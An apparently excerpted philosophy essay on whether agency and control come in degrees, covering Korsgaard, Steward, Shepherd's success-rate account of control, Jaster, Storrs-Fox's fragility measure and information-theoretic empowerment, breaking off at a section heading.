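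Content sensitivity can be coarse or fine. When Kelley's unskilled darts player hits the bullseye, he has almost no robustness, because he would probably have missed if he had aimed at it a moment later. But if he had aimed at the floor, he would have hit the floor. His control over hitting the bullseye therefore comes only from coarse sensitivity.

Some philosophers will object that whether someone acts depends on what actually happens, not on what would have happened. Imagine a man who raises his arm because he means to, while a bystander with unusual powers stands ready to stop him if his aim or his situation changes in the slightest. The bystander never has to intervene. The man seems to have acted, but he would have failed in nearly all slightly different circumstances. Kelley replies that we must also consider what would have happened without the bystander, where the man would usually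 succeed. She admits that these possibilities are more distant, so his control is deficient, but thinks it is enough for action. If there is no bystander and the arm would have stayed down given virtually any change, she doubts that his aim explains the movement.

Her reply is reasonable, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to measure control. The man's success rate is close to zero if the bystander appears in every test case and close to perfect if the bystander appears in none. The definition of robustness doesn't specify which circumstances count, so somebody has to decide.

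### Being more or less fully an action

Christine Korsgaard comes much closer to supplying the missing premise. In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard (2009) holds that to act is to make oneself the cause of some end. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, explains how she derives two requirements from this, which she calls efficacy and autonomy. If I am to cause the end, I must take some effective means to it. If *I* am to cause it, my behaviour must come from my own activity and not from a mere force at work in me. She argues that being autonomous involves following Kant's categorical imperative, which in her version means acting only on principles that one can will as universal laws. Efficacy and autonomy are constitutive standards, meaning that something must meet them to be an action at all.

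If behaviour must meet the standards of reason to be an action, irrational action seems impossible. Korsgaard answers by comparing actions to houses. A house has to give shelter, yet a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a defective one. We say a structure isn't a house only when it fails altogether. In the same way, she thinks, a somewhat irrational action is a defective action, and behaviour stops being action only when it fails the standards of reason altogether.

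The comparison with houses doesn't prove that action is graded. Houses vary in quality, but the leaky house is arguably just as much a house as the one next door. In a later paper, Korsgaard says that an object must meet its constitutive standard "at least to some extent" to be the kind of object it is, which is compatible with a single threshold. In a note to the same paper, she makes the stronger claim that an object falls under a concept only *to the extent* that it meets the standards the concept gives. She recognises this as a form of Platonism, on which things are what they are by sharing in a perfect version of their kind. If the stronger claim is true, and behaviour can meet the standards of action more or less well, then behaviour can be more or less fully an action.

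The stronger statement isn't true of everything. A chess move that loses the queen for nothing is terrible, but it is as much a move as any a grandmaster makes. Korsgaard could fairly reply that the constitutive standard for a chess move is legality, which a move either meets or doesn't. But then she has to show that the standards of action can be met to different degrees, as the standard of providing shelter can.

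Garnett doubts that Korsgaard can account for degrees of agency. In arguing for the categorical imperative, Korsgaard claims that a person who acts on particular impulses, with no general principle, is not an agent but a "mere heap" of impulses. On that argument, a person either identifies with a principle or does not, and it is hard to see a middle ground. Korsgaard introduces degrees by adding that some principles unify an agent better than others. Unity may well be graded, but Garnett points out that this is a new and more demanding standard, and that Korsgaard argues only implicitly that meeting it is also part of being an agent.

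*Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* (Rose-Barry 2017) raises a further difficulty, arguing that Korsgaard's account cannot make adequate room for evil actions and agents. Take a poisoner who plans for a year, adjusts to every setback and kills exactly the person he meant to kill. He has about as much control over what he does as anyone could have. If his action is still defective because of the principle behind it, then the degree to which something is an action differs from the degree of control over it. Korsgaard might be right about that, but then her view would not help repair an argument that starts from degrees of control.

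According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Velleman concludes that the causal theory captures, at best, defective actions. It leaves out the agent's participation, and so misses "human action par excellence", which philosophers often call full-blooded action. In an example that Kelley also cites, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. Offhand remarks provoke him, he raises his voice, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve was behind what he said. His own mental states caused the quarrel, but he may feel that his resentment was talking, rather than him. Velleman thinks an agent participates through a motive she cannot disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

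Alfred Mele replies that a desire can't be the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide as agents do. He adds that someone who disowns his motive still participates, though defectively. Kelley would probably agree about the quarrel. On her theory, sabotaging a friendship from a hidden motive can be an action if the motive is well enough integrated with the rest of the person to be his.

Even if Velleman is right, dividing action into ordinary and full-blooded gives only two grades. An exam can have a pass mark of 50 and award a distinction at 70 without making passing a matter of degree. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman also argues that action has a constitutive aim, which sets what counts as success in action as such. If people can achieve that aim to different degrees, his view could yield a proper scale of action, but it would be a scale of success *in* acting.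 Whether less successful actions are also less fully actions is the same question that the leaky house raised.

Degrees of agency might still be useful in practice. People with a mental illness sometimes wonder whether an outburst came from them or from the illness. *Re-Solving the Self-Illness Ambiguity* proposes that they stop treating agency as all-or-nothing, and borrows a scalar model from the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, in which a person's agency depends partly on how alienated she is from what she does. "It was partly me" is often a more truthful answer than yes or no. But someone who denies that agency comes in degrees can accept that answer and interpret it as describing what caused the outburst or how much control the person had.

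### Either she acted or she didn't

Helen Steward's account of agency seems to allow no halfway cases. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* (2012), she describes agency as a two-way power, the power to do something or not to do it. When an agent acts, she settles at that moment what will happen in some part of her body. If earlier events and the laws of nature had already made every detail of the movement inevitable, she would have contributed nothing, and the movement would not have been her action.

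Steward requires only that the movement has *some* description under which the agent could have refrained. She allows that a mother whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to stop herself from running in, but the mother can still go in by the front door or the back. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to ignore it, but it can still take one route or another, creep faster or slower, and pause or not.

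Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees will want to count these open details. The cat settles its route and its timing, while a person with a free afternoon settles whether to go out at all. Steward agrees that instinct constrains other animals more than it constrains us, and that this is a difference in degree of freedom. She can accept this and still hold that agency itself is all-or-nothing. A woman with four siblings has more siblings than a woman with one, but she is not more of a sister. Likewise, how much agents settle may vary greatly, but an agent must settle something, and whether it does is a yes-or-no matter.

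The weak point of Steward's line is that it requires determinism to be false. If the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, then on her view nobody has ever acted. Steward accepts this consequence. She argues that nothing we now know shows determinism to be true of the whole of reality, and says she would withdraw her claim about agency if physicists proved that it was. Many people are surer that they sometimes act than of anything in physics, and they will look for a line that doesn't depend on physics.

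On Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson's view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. She did one thing, which was intentional as "turning on the light" and unintentional as "alerting the burglar". The first description is enough to make it an action. It may also have been intentional as "turning on the hall light" or "turning on the light with the switch", but these further descriptions don't make it any more of an action.

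A defender of degrees can reply that there are intermediate cases even under a single description. It is unclear, for example, whether the climber dropped his partner intentionally, or whether the darts player intentionally hit the bullseye. Some hard cases are more ordinary. Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, mentions sneezing, children laughing at a clown, and being in the grip of a compulsion, and suggests that we find these hard to classify because they share some of the special features of clear actions. These cases show that "intentional" has no sharp boundary and probably depends on something that comes in degrees, but they don't show that some clear cases of action are more fully actions than others.

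For individual actions, then, the all-or-nothing view is stronger. Apart from Korsgaard's contested claim about concepts, nobody has given a good reason to think that a well-struck penalty is more of an action than a feeble one. Talk of degrees is more natural for agency as a capacity, because a greater capacity to act can mean being able to do more things or to do them more dependably. An opponent can insist that anything with the capacity at all is equally an agent, but the two sides may then agree about everything the agent can do and disagree only about how to use the word "agent".

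### When neither agent has more

If agency as a capacity is graded because control is, it varies along as many dimensions as control does. Suppose we measure three bakers on two of these dimensions. We test robustness by sending each baker to twenty unfamiliar kitchens to make their usual loaf. We test content sensitivity by asking each baker to make different kinds of bread in their own kitchen.

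| Baker | Kitchens, out of 20, in which the usual loaf succeeds | Kinds of bread baked on request at home |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | 18 | 2 |
| Piotr | 5 | 15 |
| Lena | 4 | 1 |

One cautious rule is that one baker has more control than another if she does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. By this rule, Marta and Piotr both have more control over their baking than Lena. The ranking is only partial because the rule does not rank Marta and Piotr against each other.

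This is different from a tie. If Marta and Piotr were exactly level, any small improvement would put one of them ahead. But if Marta learns a third kind of bread, she still doesn't have more control than Piotr on this rule. Adding up the columns gives them 20 points each, but that tie is meaningless because the totals depend on how we count kinds of bread. If we had counted seeded and plain versions separately, Piotr might have had 25 kinds and Marta 3, which would have put him well ahead although neither had learned anything.

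As the number of dimensions grows, more pairs of agents cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose each dimension is independent, equally likely to favour either agent, and never tied. With *d* dimensions, the chance that one agent is ahead on all of them is 2 × (1/2)*ᵈ*, which is a half for two dimensions, a quarter for three and a sixteenth for five. Real abilities tend to go together, so more pairs could be ranked than this calculation suggests. But the list of dimensions could easily be long. Ferrero's account of full-blooded human agency includes long-term planning, knowing what one is doing and why, and adjusting one's behaviour to reasons. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes the agency of artificial systems with a profile instead of a total.

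Ferrero raises the more radical possibility that more complex kinds of agency transform the powers simpler agents have, rather than just adding new ones. If they only add powers, an agent with the extra powers would rank higher by the cautious rule. But if being able to plan and give reasons changes what it is for a person to chase something, then her skill at chasing and a dog's are not two amounts of the same thing, and comparing them even on that one dimension would be doubtful.

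A partial ranking can still have a threshold, as long as whenever one agent has enough control to qualify, so does any agent who does at least as well on every dimension. A lot of robustness might make up for very little content sensitivity, or the reverse. Kelley's theory seems to need this kind of threshold, since she counts both the steady player's free throw and the versatile player's as actions without saying which player had more control.

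## How reliably can an agent do what it sets out to do?

A success rate measures robustness, the steady player's strength, and Joshua Shepherd has built a theory of control on this idea. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, complained that writers on action described special kinds of control, such as executive and attentional control, without giving a general account of what control is. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, expanded and revised his own account. In both works he distinguishes the control someone exercises on one occasion from the control she possesses.

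### Matching the plan

For Shepherd, an intention contains a plan, which may be as simple as "move left" or as detailed as a recipe. People exercise control to the extent that what they do matches the plan. In one of his examples, Becky intends her basketball shot to drop through the hoop without touching the rim or the backboard. The ball hits the front of the rim, then the backboard, and falls in. She exercised a good deal of control, but less than if the ball had gone in cleanly. She would have exercised less if it had fallen an inch shorter and bounced out, and even less if it had missed everything.

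On this account, scoring does not in itself add to control. Suppose one of Becky's shots hits the back of the rim, bounces oddly off the top of the backboard and drops in, while another comes closer to going in cleanly but rolls out. More than one philosopher suggested to Shepherd that Becky had more control over the shot that scored. He replies that they are ignoring the odd bounce. A coach who cared about Becky's next hundred shots would probably agree with him.

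A result can also match an agent's plan by luck. Shepherd describes a batter, Frankie, whose swing is so bad that when his coach puts a ball on a tee, he hits the tee more often than the ball. After seeing a film about believing in yourself, Frankie shuts his eyes in his next game, intends to hit a home run, and hits one. The result matches his plan perfectly, but he had almost no control over where the ball went. If the pitch had been one mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or if his arms had been slightly more tired, he would almost certainly have missed.

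### Counting successes

Frankie lacks what Shepherd calls flexible repeatability, and the control a person possesses is a measure of it. To find it, we fix an intention and decide how close to the plan counts as success. We then take a large, well-chosen set of possible circumstances in which the person has that intention and tries to carry it out:

control possessed = circumstances in which she succeeds ÷ all circumstances in the set

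Shepherd applies this to Bill, who is throwing darts at a bullseye. In a set of 100 circumstances, Bill hits the bullseye 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw must land to count as a success. These scores can rank people differently. If Bill's friend Dana hits the bullseye 15 times but lands within five inches only 70 times, she has more control than Bill over hitting the bullseye but less over landing within five inches of it.

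The 100 circumstances are possible ones, and most of them never happen. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defends a similar theory and distinguishes a person's modal success rate, the share of relevant possible situations in which she succeeds, from her track record, the share of actual attempts in which she succeeds. The track record is only evidence about the modal rate, and often weaker evidence than it looks. If Bill really threw 100 darts and hit 11 bullseyes, a standard 95% confidence interval for his underlying rate would run from about 6% to 19%, and even that assumes his throws were a fair sample of the relevant situations.

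Comparing people is also difficult, because two darts players who both want to hit the triple twenty may have different plans for doing it. A professional's plan may include his grip, his stance and where to direct his attention, while an amateur's may be little more than "throw it there". Measuring each against his own plan would hold the professional to a stricter standard, so Shepherd measures both against the goal they share.

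### Pressure and unfamiliar pubs

Nic, another basketball player in Shepherd's examples, makes 91% of his free throws. With no time left and his team one point behind, he stands alone at the line in front of a screaming crowd. He has missed his last three, he is very nervous, and he misses again. He needed to calm down and shoot as he normally does, and it would be odd to say that he missed because he didn't want it enough.

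Shepherd uses the term "interfering motivation" for desires, urges and fears that tend to undermine what a person is trying to do. Hot control is the success rate in circumstances that include interfering motivation, and cold control is the success rate in circumstances without it. People can succeed despite interfering motivation. For example, Jim and Kim are both trying to lose weight, and both often want a strong beer after dinner. Jim usually gives in and loses 7 of the 15 pounds he intended to lose. Kim copes with the desire and loses all 10 pounds she intended to lose. Many people with addictions have good cold control over abstaining but poor hot control.

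Shepherd also distinguishes narrow from wide control. We measure narrow control by keeping everything outside the person fixed and varying only what goes on inside her, such as her thoughts, attention and tiredness. We measure wide control by varying the surroundings as well. An amateur may be quite good at darts in his own pub with his own darts but worse in other pubs or with other darts, whereas a professional stays accurate almost anywhere.

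The two distinctions can be combined, so a person has at least four success rates for any one aim. Shepherd thinks hot and wide circumstances come closest to real life, while cold and narrow ones make it easier to see what the person herself contributes. A clinic that tests a patient's hand movements in a quiet room is probably measuring something close to cold, narrow control, which may be a poor guide to how she will manage in a crowded kitchen with her family watching.

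### Who chooses the circumstances?

According to Shepherd, the investigator chooses the set of cases, within limits. The set must be large, because a pair of cases, one in which Frankie hits a home run and one in which he misses, doesn't show how lucky he was. Shepherd counts a set as large enough when adding cases no longer changes the result much. The investigator must also specify what stays fixed, what varies and how far, and may need to say how likely each variation is. Shepherd compares this to building a causal model of the person in her surroundings. Beyond these requirements, the choice depends on what the investigator wants to know.

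The choice of circumstances can decide which of two agents is more reliable. Suppose Nic makes 90% of his free throws in an empty gym and 50% in front of a hostile crowd, while a teammate makes 74% in both. Let *q* be the share of circumstances that include a crowd, which nothing about either player determines. Nic's rate is then 90 − 40*q* per cent, so he beats his teammate if *q* is below 0.4 and loses to him if it is above.

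Shepherd rejects one way around the problem, which is to pool every well-chosen set and call the result a person's total control. He imagines an agent who scores 0.8 on one set, 0.7 on another and 0.26 on a third. A pooled score would hide why the agent does so badly on the third, which is probably what a coach or a doctor most wants to know. He thinks an agent's control is more like "a multi-dimensional histogram than a single number". People are speaking loosely when they say that one darts player has much more control than another, and in some cases there will be no clear answer about who has more.

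Measured control depends on which circumstances are considered, but that doesn't seem to make it a matter of opinion. A car uses one amount of fuel per mile in town and another on the motorway. Both figures are facts about the car, although any combined figure depends on an assumption about where people drive. In many practical cases, the purpose of the measurement also determines which circumstances to consider. An authority deciding whether a woman with a tremor may drive should consider the roads and weather she would drive in, not a racetrack.

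Shepherd's method is less helpful when we want to know how much control someone had over one past action, because that purpose doesn't settle which features of the occasion to hold fixed. The man whose arm would have stayed down if a bystander had intervened still scores near zero or near one, depending on whether the set includes the bystander.

### The hand that shook

Shepherd wanted his theory to solve the problem of deviant causation, an old problem for causal theories of action. In an example he takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. In one of Donald Davidson's examples, a man tries to kill someone by shooting him. He misses, but the noise frightens a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. In both cases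 the intention causes the intended result, but the man doesn't bring it about intentionally. Philosophers have struggled to say what the right kind of causation is without simply defining it as the kind in which the agent is in control.

Shepherd's first attempt at defining the exercise of control ran into the same difficulty, because it required behaviour to match the plan without deviant causation. He avoids this by first defining what it is to possess control. Roughly, a success is free of deviance if it lies within the range that the agent normally achieves across the set of circumstances, and if it comes about by a route that normally leads to success in those circumstances. The shaking hand fails the second condition, because it would probably have missed the glass if the glass had stood a few inches to the left or the man had been holding his notes. The pigs example fails it more obviously,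 because there are usually no pigs nearby when someone misses with a rifle.

In the later version, we have to build the set around the actual occasion. Shepherd imagines Tormund, who is anxious but well rested, and who succeeds at something by concentrating hard. Succeeding that way is unusual for him when he is anxious but fairly normal when he is rested. If we built the set around his anxiety alone, his success would look like a fluke, and if we built it around his rest alone, it would look routine. The set has to reflect both facts, along with anything else that affects the result.

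Even without deviance, luck plays a part in single attempts. Shepherd gives the example of Dwight, a basketball player who makes half of his free throws. If he misses one and makes the next, and the only difference is random noise in his nerves and muscles, Shepherd says Dwight exercised no more control over the second than over the first. This is plausible, and it means the amount of control someone exercised in one attempt is better stated as a range than as an exact figure.

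*APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd 2021) sets out an exchange from a symposium on the book, where the philosophers Kim Frost and Sarah Paul questioned the theory. Paul's objection concerns things that are easy to do. Harry Frankfurt described a man who intends to spill his martini and whose nerves then make him spill it. Spilling a martini is so easy that, in most circumstances, one tremor is enough. If so, the man's nerves are a reliable way of producing the spill, and Shepherd's account does not count the case as deviant.

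Shepherd accepts part of this. He imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce completely random movements. When the angel intends to fall, it always succeeds, because any movement will make it fall. Shepherd says these falls involve no deviance. But he thinks spilling a real martini is more complicated, and that when people picture the case, they compare the jittery spill with a more controlled spill that was perhaps part of the plan. He adds that if a person's nerves and plan would produce exactly the same behaviour in all circumstances, there is no real difference between them.

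That last step is premature, because the difference may appear only when we vary the plan. Suppose the man had intended to count to ten and then spill the drink on the carpet. Someone in control of his hand would have waited, but the tremor would have come at the same moment as before and spilled the drink down his shirt. Shepherd's measure can't detect this difference because it holds the plan fixed.

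The two men differ in content sensitivity, which John Bishop, in a theory that Shepherd contrasts with his own, makes the test of whether someone is exercising control. Erasmus Mayr offers a counterexample to that test. One man can wiggle his ears but can't vary how he wiggles them. Another can't normally wiggle his, but intends to, and by some fluke they move. Neither man passes Bishop's test, because neither's wiggling would have followed a more detailed plan, yet the first man acted and the second didn't. Shepherd answers that only the first man can do it again, which seems right. A good account of deviance probably needs to test for both content sensitivity and repeatability.

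Frost's more general doubt is that choosing the circumstances requires a lot of causal knowledge, which may include knowing which cases are deviant. If so, Shepherd hasn't explained deviance in terms of something else. Shepherd replies that the problem has no solution of the kind Frost has in mind, and that the right approach is to understand how to move past it. This is a large concession if the aim was to define action without using the idea of action, but it matters much less for measurement. Someone testing a patient's grip can rule out most flukes by repeating the test, without defining deviance.

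### A killer who can barely shoot

Shepherd also claims that nobody does anything intentionally without enough control over it. In Frost's best counterexample, a would-be murderer with late-stage Parkinson's disease fires a gun in spasms into a dark room where he hopes his victim is. Nearly every shot he could have fired would have missed, but this one kills the victim. Frost says this is first-degree murder and a plain case of intentional killing, however unreliable the shooter was.

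Shepherd and Frost had a similar disagreement about a real basketball game. In the last game of Shepherd's school career, an opponent jumped with his back to the basket, flipped the ball up awkwardly and scored the winning points because of a wild spin. Shepherd denies that the player made the shot intentionally. Frost points out that the player didn't throw the ball towards the net by accident, since he knew where the net was. Shepherd agrees, and says that the player did some things intentionally, but that making the shot was not one of them.

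Shepherd responds to the murderer example by saying that moral judgements shouldn't guide a theory of intentional action, and that people may be fully responsible for some things they did with too little control to have done them intentionally. He also allows that the control required varies a lot from case to case, and says he doesn't want to argue too hard over the word "intentional".

We can test this reply with a case that involves the same control but no crime. Suppose the same man fires into the same dark room, with the same spasms, hoping to break a plate for a bet, and breaks it. Anyone who thinks he killed intentionally but broke the plate by luck is responding to something other than control, which supports Shepherd. Others will say he did both intentionally, because in each case he was trying to do exactly what he did. For them, Frost's objection stands. But neither side thinks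 the shooter had much control over whether his victim died, so the example threatens Shepherd's claim about what intentional action requires, not his measure of control.

### Failing even to try

Both Shepherd's formula and Jaster's leave out situations in which the agent never tries. On Jaster's view, being able to do something means succeeding often enough across the relevant possible situations in which one intends to do it. The context determines how often is enough. We wouldn't normally say that a darts player who hits the bullseye once in a hundred throws is able to hit it, but in some conversations we might.

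Above that threshold, abilities come in degrees. Jaster adds that the quality of a performance can matter as well as its frequency, and suggests a formula that combines them:

overall success rate = (*m* × reliability) + (*n* × achievement)

Reliability is the share of relevant situations in which the person performs the action at all. Achievement is, in the simplest version, the average quality of her performance, with 1 for an ideal performance and 0 for none. Jaster's formula weights the two scores by *m* and *n*, which depend on what matters in the context. Suppose one pianist always gets through a piece but plays it at a quality of 0.5, and another plays it perfectly 60% of the time and breaks down otherwise. The first scores 1 for reliability and 0.5 for achievement, and the second scores 0.6 for both. With equal weights the first pianist is better, but if only achievement counts, the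 second is. Shepherd would keep the two scores separate. Jaster says she offers the formula only as a toy model and doesn't think anyone actually does the calculation.

An old example by Keith Lehrer, which Storrs-Fox retells, is a challenge for views of this kind. A woman has a pathological aversion to red sugar balls because they remind her of blood. If she tried to take one from a bowl, she would succeed, since nothing is wrong with her hands. But she can't bring herself to try, so she can't take one. A theory on which people can do whatever they would do if they tried wrongly implies that she can.

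Jaster's proportion view correctly implies that the woman is unable to take a sugar ball. If we hold her aversion fixed, she doesn't intend to take one in any relevant situation. Her success rate is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so she doesn't have a sufficiently high one. Jaster concludes that, in general, nobody is able to do something unless they intend to do it in at least one relevant situation.

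That works when someone can't try at all. Storrs-Fox's graded obstruction problem concerns people who can try, but not dependably. The small mental errors that Sripada blames for relapses can also stop a person before she tries. His example is Emma, who has no aversion to sugar balls and always gets one if she tries, but sometimes gets distracted before trying.

Suppose Emma manages to try 80% of the time and succeeds whenever she tries. A theory that counts only the situations in which she tries would score her as infallible. Her score would be the same if she managed to try 10% of the time, or 1%, but at 0% it would drop from perfect to no ability. This can't be right, because she gets steadily worse at taking sugar balls as her attention gets worse.

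Jaster discusses a similar case, a "mild phobic" in therapy who only occasionally manages to form the intention to touch a spider, but who does touch it on those occasions. She agrees that this person is better at touching spiders than someone whose phobia never lets her form the intention, and that the ability to intend must therefore come in degrees. At the end of her book, she leaves open how to measure that ability, but tentatively suggests looking at situations in which a person has an overriding reason to form the intention and counting how often the person forms it.

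Storrs-Fox has two objections to this suggestion. First, people sometimes fail to intend what they have most reason to do because they don't feel like it. Someone who ought to eat his spinach may not intend to because he dislikes it, which doesn't show that he is unable to. Second, an overriding reason can itself make an intention harder to form. A person who could easily form an intention on an ordinary day might freeze if a great deal depended on it, as Nic did at the free-throw line. Counting how often he forms it under pressure would then underrate his ability on the ordinary day.

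Shepherd can reply that his formula measures control over carrying out an intention, not forming one. He suggests treating control over a decision as control in the service of a further intention to decide what to do. But a person can also fail to form that further intention, so the same problem arises for it.

The obvious fix is to multiply how often an agent tries by how often it succeeds when it tries. If Emma tries 80% of the time and always succeeds when she tries, her score is 0.8. But this requires a principle for deciding which failures to try show a lack of ability, since nobody would count the hours when she is asleep or doesn't want a sugar ball.

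### Fragility

Storrs-Fox gets such a principle by starting from a successful performance. He borrows an example from J. L. Austin, who imagined missing a very short putt he was able to hole, and adds a professional golfer, Bennett, facing the same putt. If they both hole it, Austin was luckier than Bennett, because he could more easily have missed. Storrs-Fox calls a performance fragile to the extent that it was lucky in this way.

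To measure the fragility of a performance, we take all the close situations, meaning those that could easily have happened instead. We remove those in which the agent deliberately didn't do the thing. Fragility is the share of the remaining situations in which she didn't do it:

fragility = unintentional failures ÷ (successes + unintentional failures)

Suppose that in 100 close situations, an agent succeeds 70 times, fails unintentionally 10 times and deliberately holds back 20 times. The fragility of her performance is 10/80, or 12.5%, because the deliberate cases are left out. Counting them as failures would unfairly raise the figure to 30%. If Bennett missed a putt on purpose to make Austin feel better, that wouldn't show that she had trouble holing it.

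A person can unintentionally fail to do something without trying to do it. Suppose that in 4 of the 10 unintentional failures the agent got distracted before she could try. A rate based only on attempts would exclude those 4, giving her a 6/76, or about 8%, chance of failing. The fragility formula includes them. It also gives a sensible result if Emma takes a sugar ball in 80 close situations and gets distracted in the other 20: the fragility of her success is 20%.

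Which situations are close is partly a matter of judgement, as with Shepherd's sets. Storrs-Fox offers the guideline that a close success or failure must come about in much the same way as the actual performance. If a car nearly hit Bennett on her way to the course, she was lucky to get there, but her putt is no more fragile for it, because the accident would have stopped her in a very different way from a slip of the putter.

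Leaving out deliberate cases causes trouble when the obstacle works through a person's own choices. Jaster's mild phobic may stand in front of the spider wanting to touch it and find that she can't begin. That failure is unintentional, so it counts in the calculation. But she may instead feel a surge of fear and decide to leave the room. Then she deliberately doesn't touch the spider, so the case is left out. If all her failures were like this, her rare successes would have a fragility of zero. The same goes for the drinker who changes his mind every evening and then drinks on purpose. Storrs-Fox could answer that some of these choices show a lack of ability. He would then need a way to tell them from Bennett's choice to miss, which is much the same problem as saying when someone acts under a compulsion.

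### Does the best performance flatter the agent?

Fragility is a property of a single performance, but one ability can produce many performances. Storrs-Fox says that an ability is as fallible as its least fragile performance among the situations that are realistic for that agent on that occasion. He bases this partly on the meaning of "can". On the standard theory in linguistics, "she can hit the pigeon" is true if she hits it in at least one relevant possible situation. He adds that a very fragile hit doesn't count, so the sentence is true if her least fragile hit isn't too fragile.

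It is often right to score people by their best performance rather than their average. Suppose Austin can hole the putt with an ordinary shot that seldom fails, and then learns a trick shot that usually fails. If we averaged over both shots, we would rate him worse at holing putts because he had learned the trick shot. Similarly, most people can drink coffee without spilling it, even though they would probably spill it if they held the mug two feet above their mouths.

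The score makes people look more reliable than they are when they don't know which of their performances is best. Suppose a cook has two ways of making mayonnaise, one that fails 5% of the time and one that fails 60% of the time. She doesn't know which is better and picks one at random, so she fails about a third of the time. But her score is only 5%, because it is based on her least fragile performance, in which she settles on the better method. Storrs-Fox mentions a more extreme case that his theory doesn't yet cover. A person who doesn't know the code to a safe can very dependably type 83463, which happens to be the code. In one sense she is almost infallibly able to open the safe, but in another she clearly isn't.

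Estimating these scores from real attempts can also overstate an agent's reliability. Suppose an agent has ten ways of doing something, each of which fails 20% of the time, and an investigator tests each way ten times. The chance that a given method shows no failures is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, but the chance that at least one of the ten methods shows no failures is about 68%. An investigator who scored the agent by her best record would therefore usually report that she never fails, when each of her methods fails 20% of the time. To avoid this, he would have to test the best-scoring method again and use only the new results.

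## How many different outcomes can an agent bring about at will?

A success rate is measured for one fixed aim, so it misses the content sensitivity of Kelley's versatile player. Counting the outcomes an agent can produce on request would capture it, but Piotr the baker's total depended on how finely we divided his bread into kinds. It's also unclear how to count outcomes the agent produces unreliably. If Piotr's rye loaf comes out right only half the time, should it add one to his total, a half, or nothing? Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study how messages are sent, gives an exact way to handle unreliability, but we still have to decide what to count.

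### Coins and bits

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before anyone looks at it. If a variable *X* has possible values *x* with probabilities *p*(*x*), its entropy is

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, with each side contributing half. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who bets on heads will usually win. A coin with two heads has zero entropy. Three fair coins have eight equally likely results and an entropy of three bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities.

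Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. It equals the uncertainty before learning the second variable minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X*|*Y*)

Suppose Anna tosses a fair coin across the room and a friend standing nearer to it calls out the result. If the friend is always right, his call removes all of Anna's uncertainty, which is one bit. If he is right 90% of the time, whichever way the coin lands, Anna still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty after hearing him, so she learns 0.53 bits from his call. If he is right half the time, she learns nothing. If he is always wrong, and Anna knows it, she can reverse what he says, so the mutual information is a full bit again.

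### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), used these ideas to measure an agent's influence over its surroundings. They wanted a general motive for animals and robots that currently have no particular task, summed up as "keep your options open". In the board game Othello, for example, players do well to prefer positions that give them more possible moves. But the number of available actions is a poor guide to influence, because an agent has no control if all of its actions lead to the same result, even if it has a hundred of them.

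Their measure treats an agent's actions as a message and what it later senses as the message received. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that could get through:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*;*S*)

Here *A* is an action, or a sequence of actions chosen in advance, *S* is what the agent senses afterwards, and *p*(*a*) is the probability with which it chooses each action. We take the maximum over all ways of choosing because we want to measure what the agent could do, and mutual information also depends on its habits. Someone who always leaves a light switch alone sends no information through it, however well it works.

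Without noise, an agent's empowerment depends only on how many results it can reach and tell apart. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this in a survey also called *Empowerment*. Mutual information is symmetrical, so we can write it as H(*S*) − H(*S*|*A*). If each action has exactly one result, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the result, so the second term is zero. The first term, H(*S*), is largest when all the reachable results are equally likely. If the agent can reach and tell apart *k* results, its empowerment is log₂ *k*.

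Consider an agent on a large square grid that can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. If it senses its own position, its empowerment depends on how many cells it can reach. Far from the walls, it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells in *n* steps. It can reach fewer from a corner, because moving into a wall leaves it in place.

| Steps | Cells reachable in the open | Empowerment in the open | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment in a corner |
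|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |

The agent has the same five actions in both places, and so 25 sequences of two actions. In the open those 25 sequences lead to only 13 cells, because some of them end in the same cell, such as left then up and up then left.

Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment throughout a walled maze of ten cells by ten. With one step, it ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or leave, to 2.32 bits. With five steps it ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 reachable cells to about 46, and with ten steps from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be those with the shortest average distance to every other cell, so an agent that looked only ten steps ahead could tell roughly which places were central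 in the whole maze. This won't hold in every environment, because something just beyond the agent's horizon could completely change which places are central.

An agent that only sought empowerment would head for the middle of the maze and stay there. Salge and colleagues point out that it would not go where someone wanted it to if that place offered few options. But empowerment can be used as a measure even if no agent seeks it. Their later paper, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), cites research in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and did better at a control task when their empowerment was higher.

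### When actions misfire

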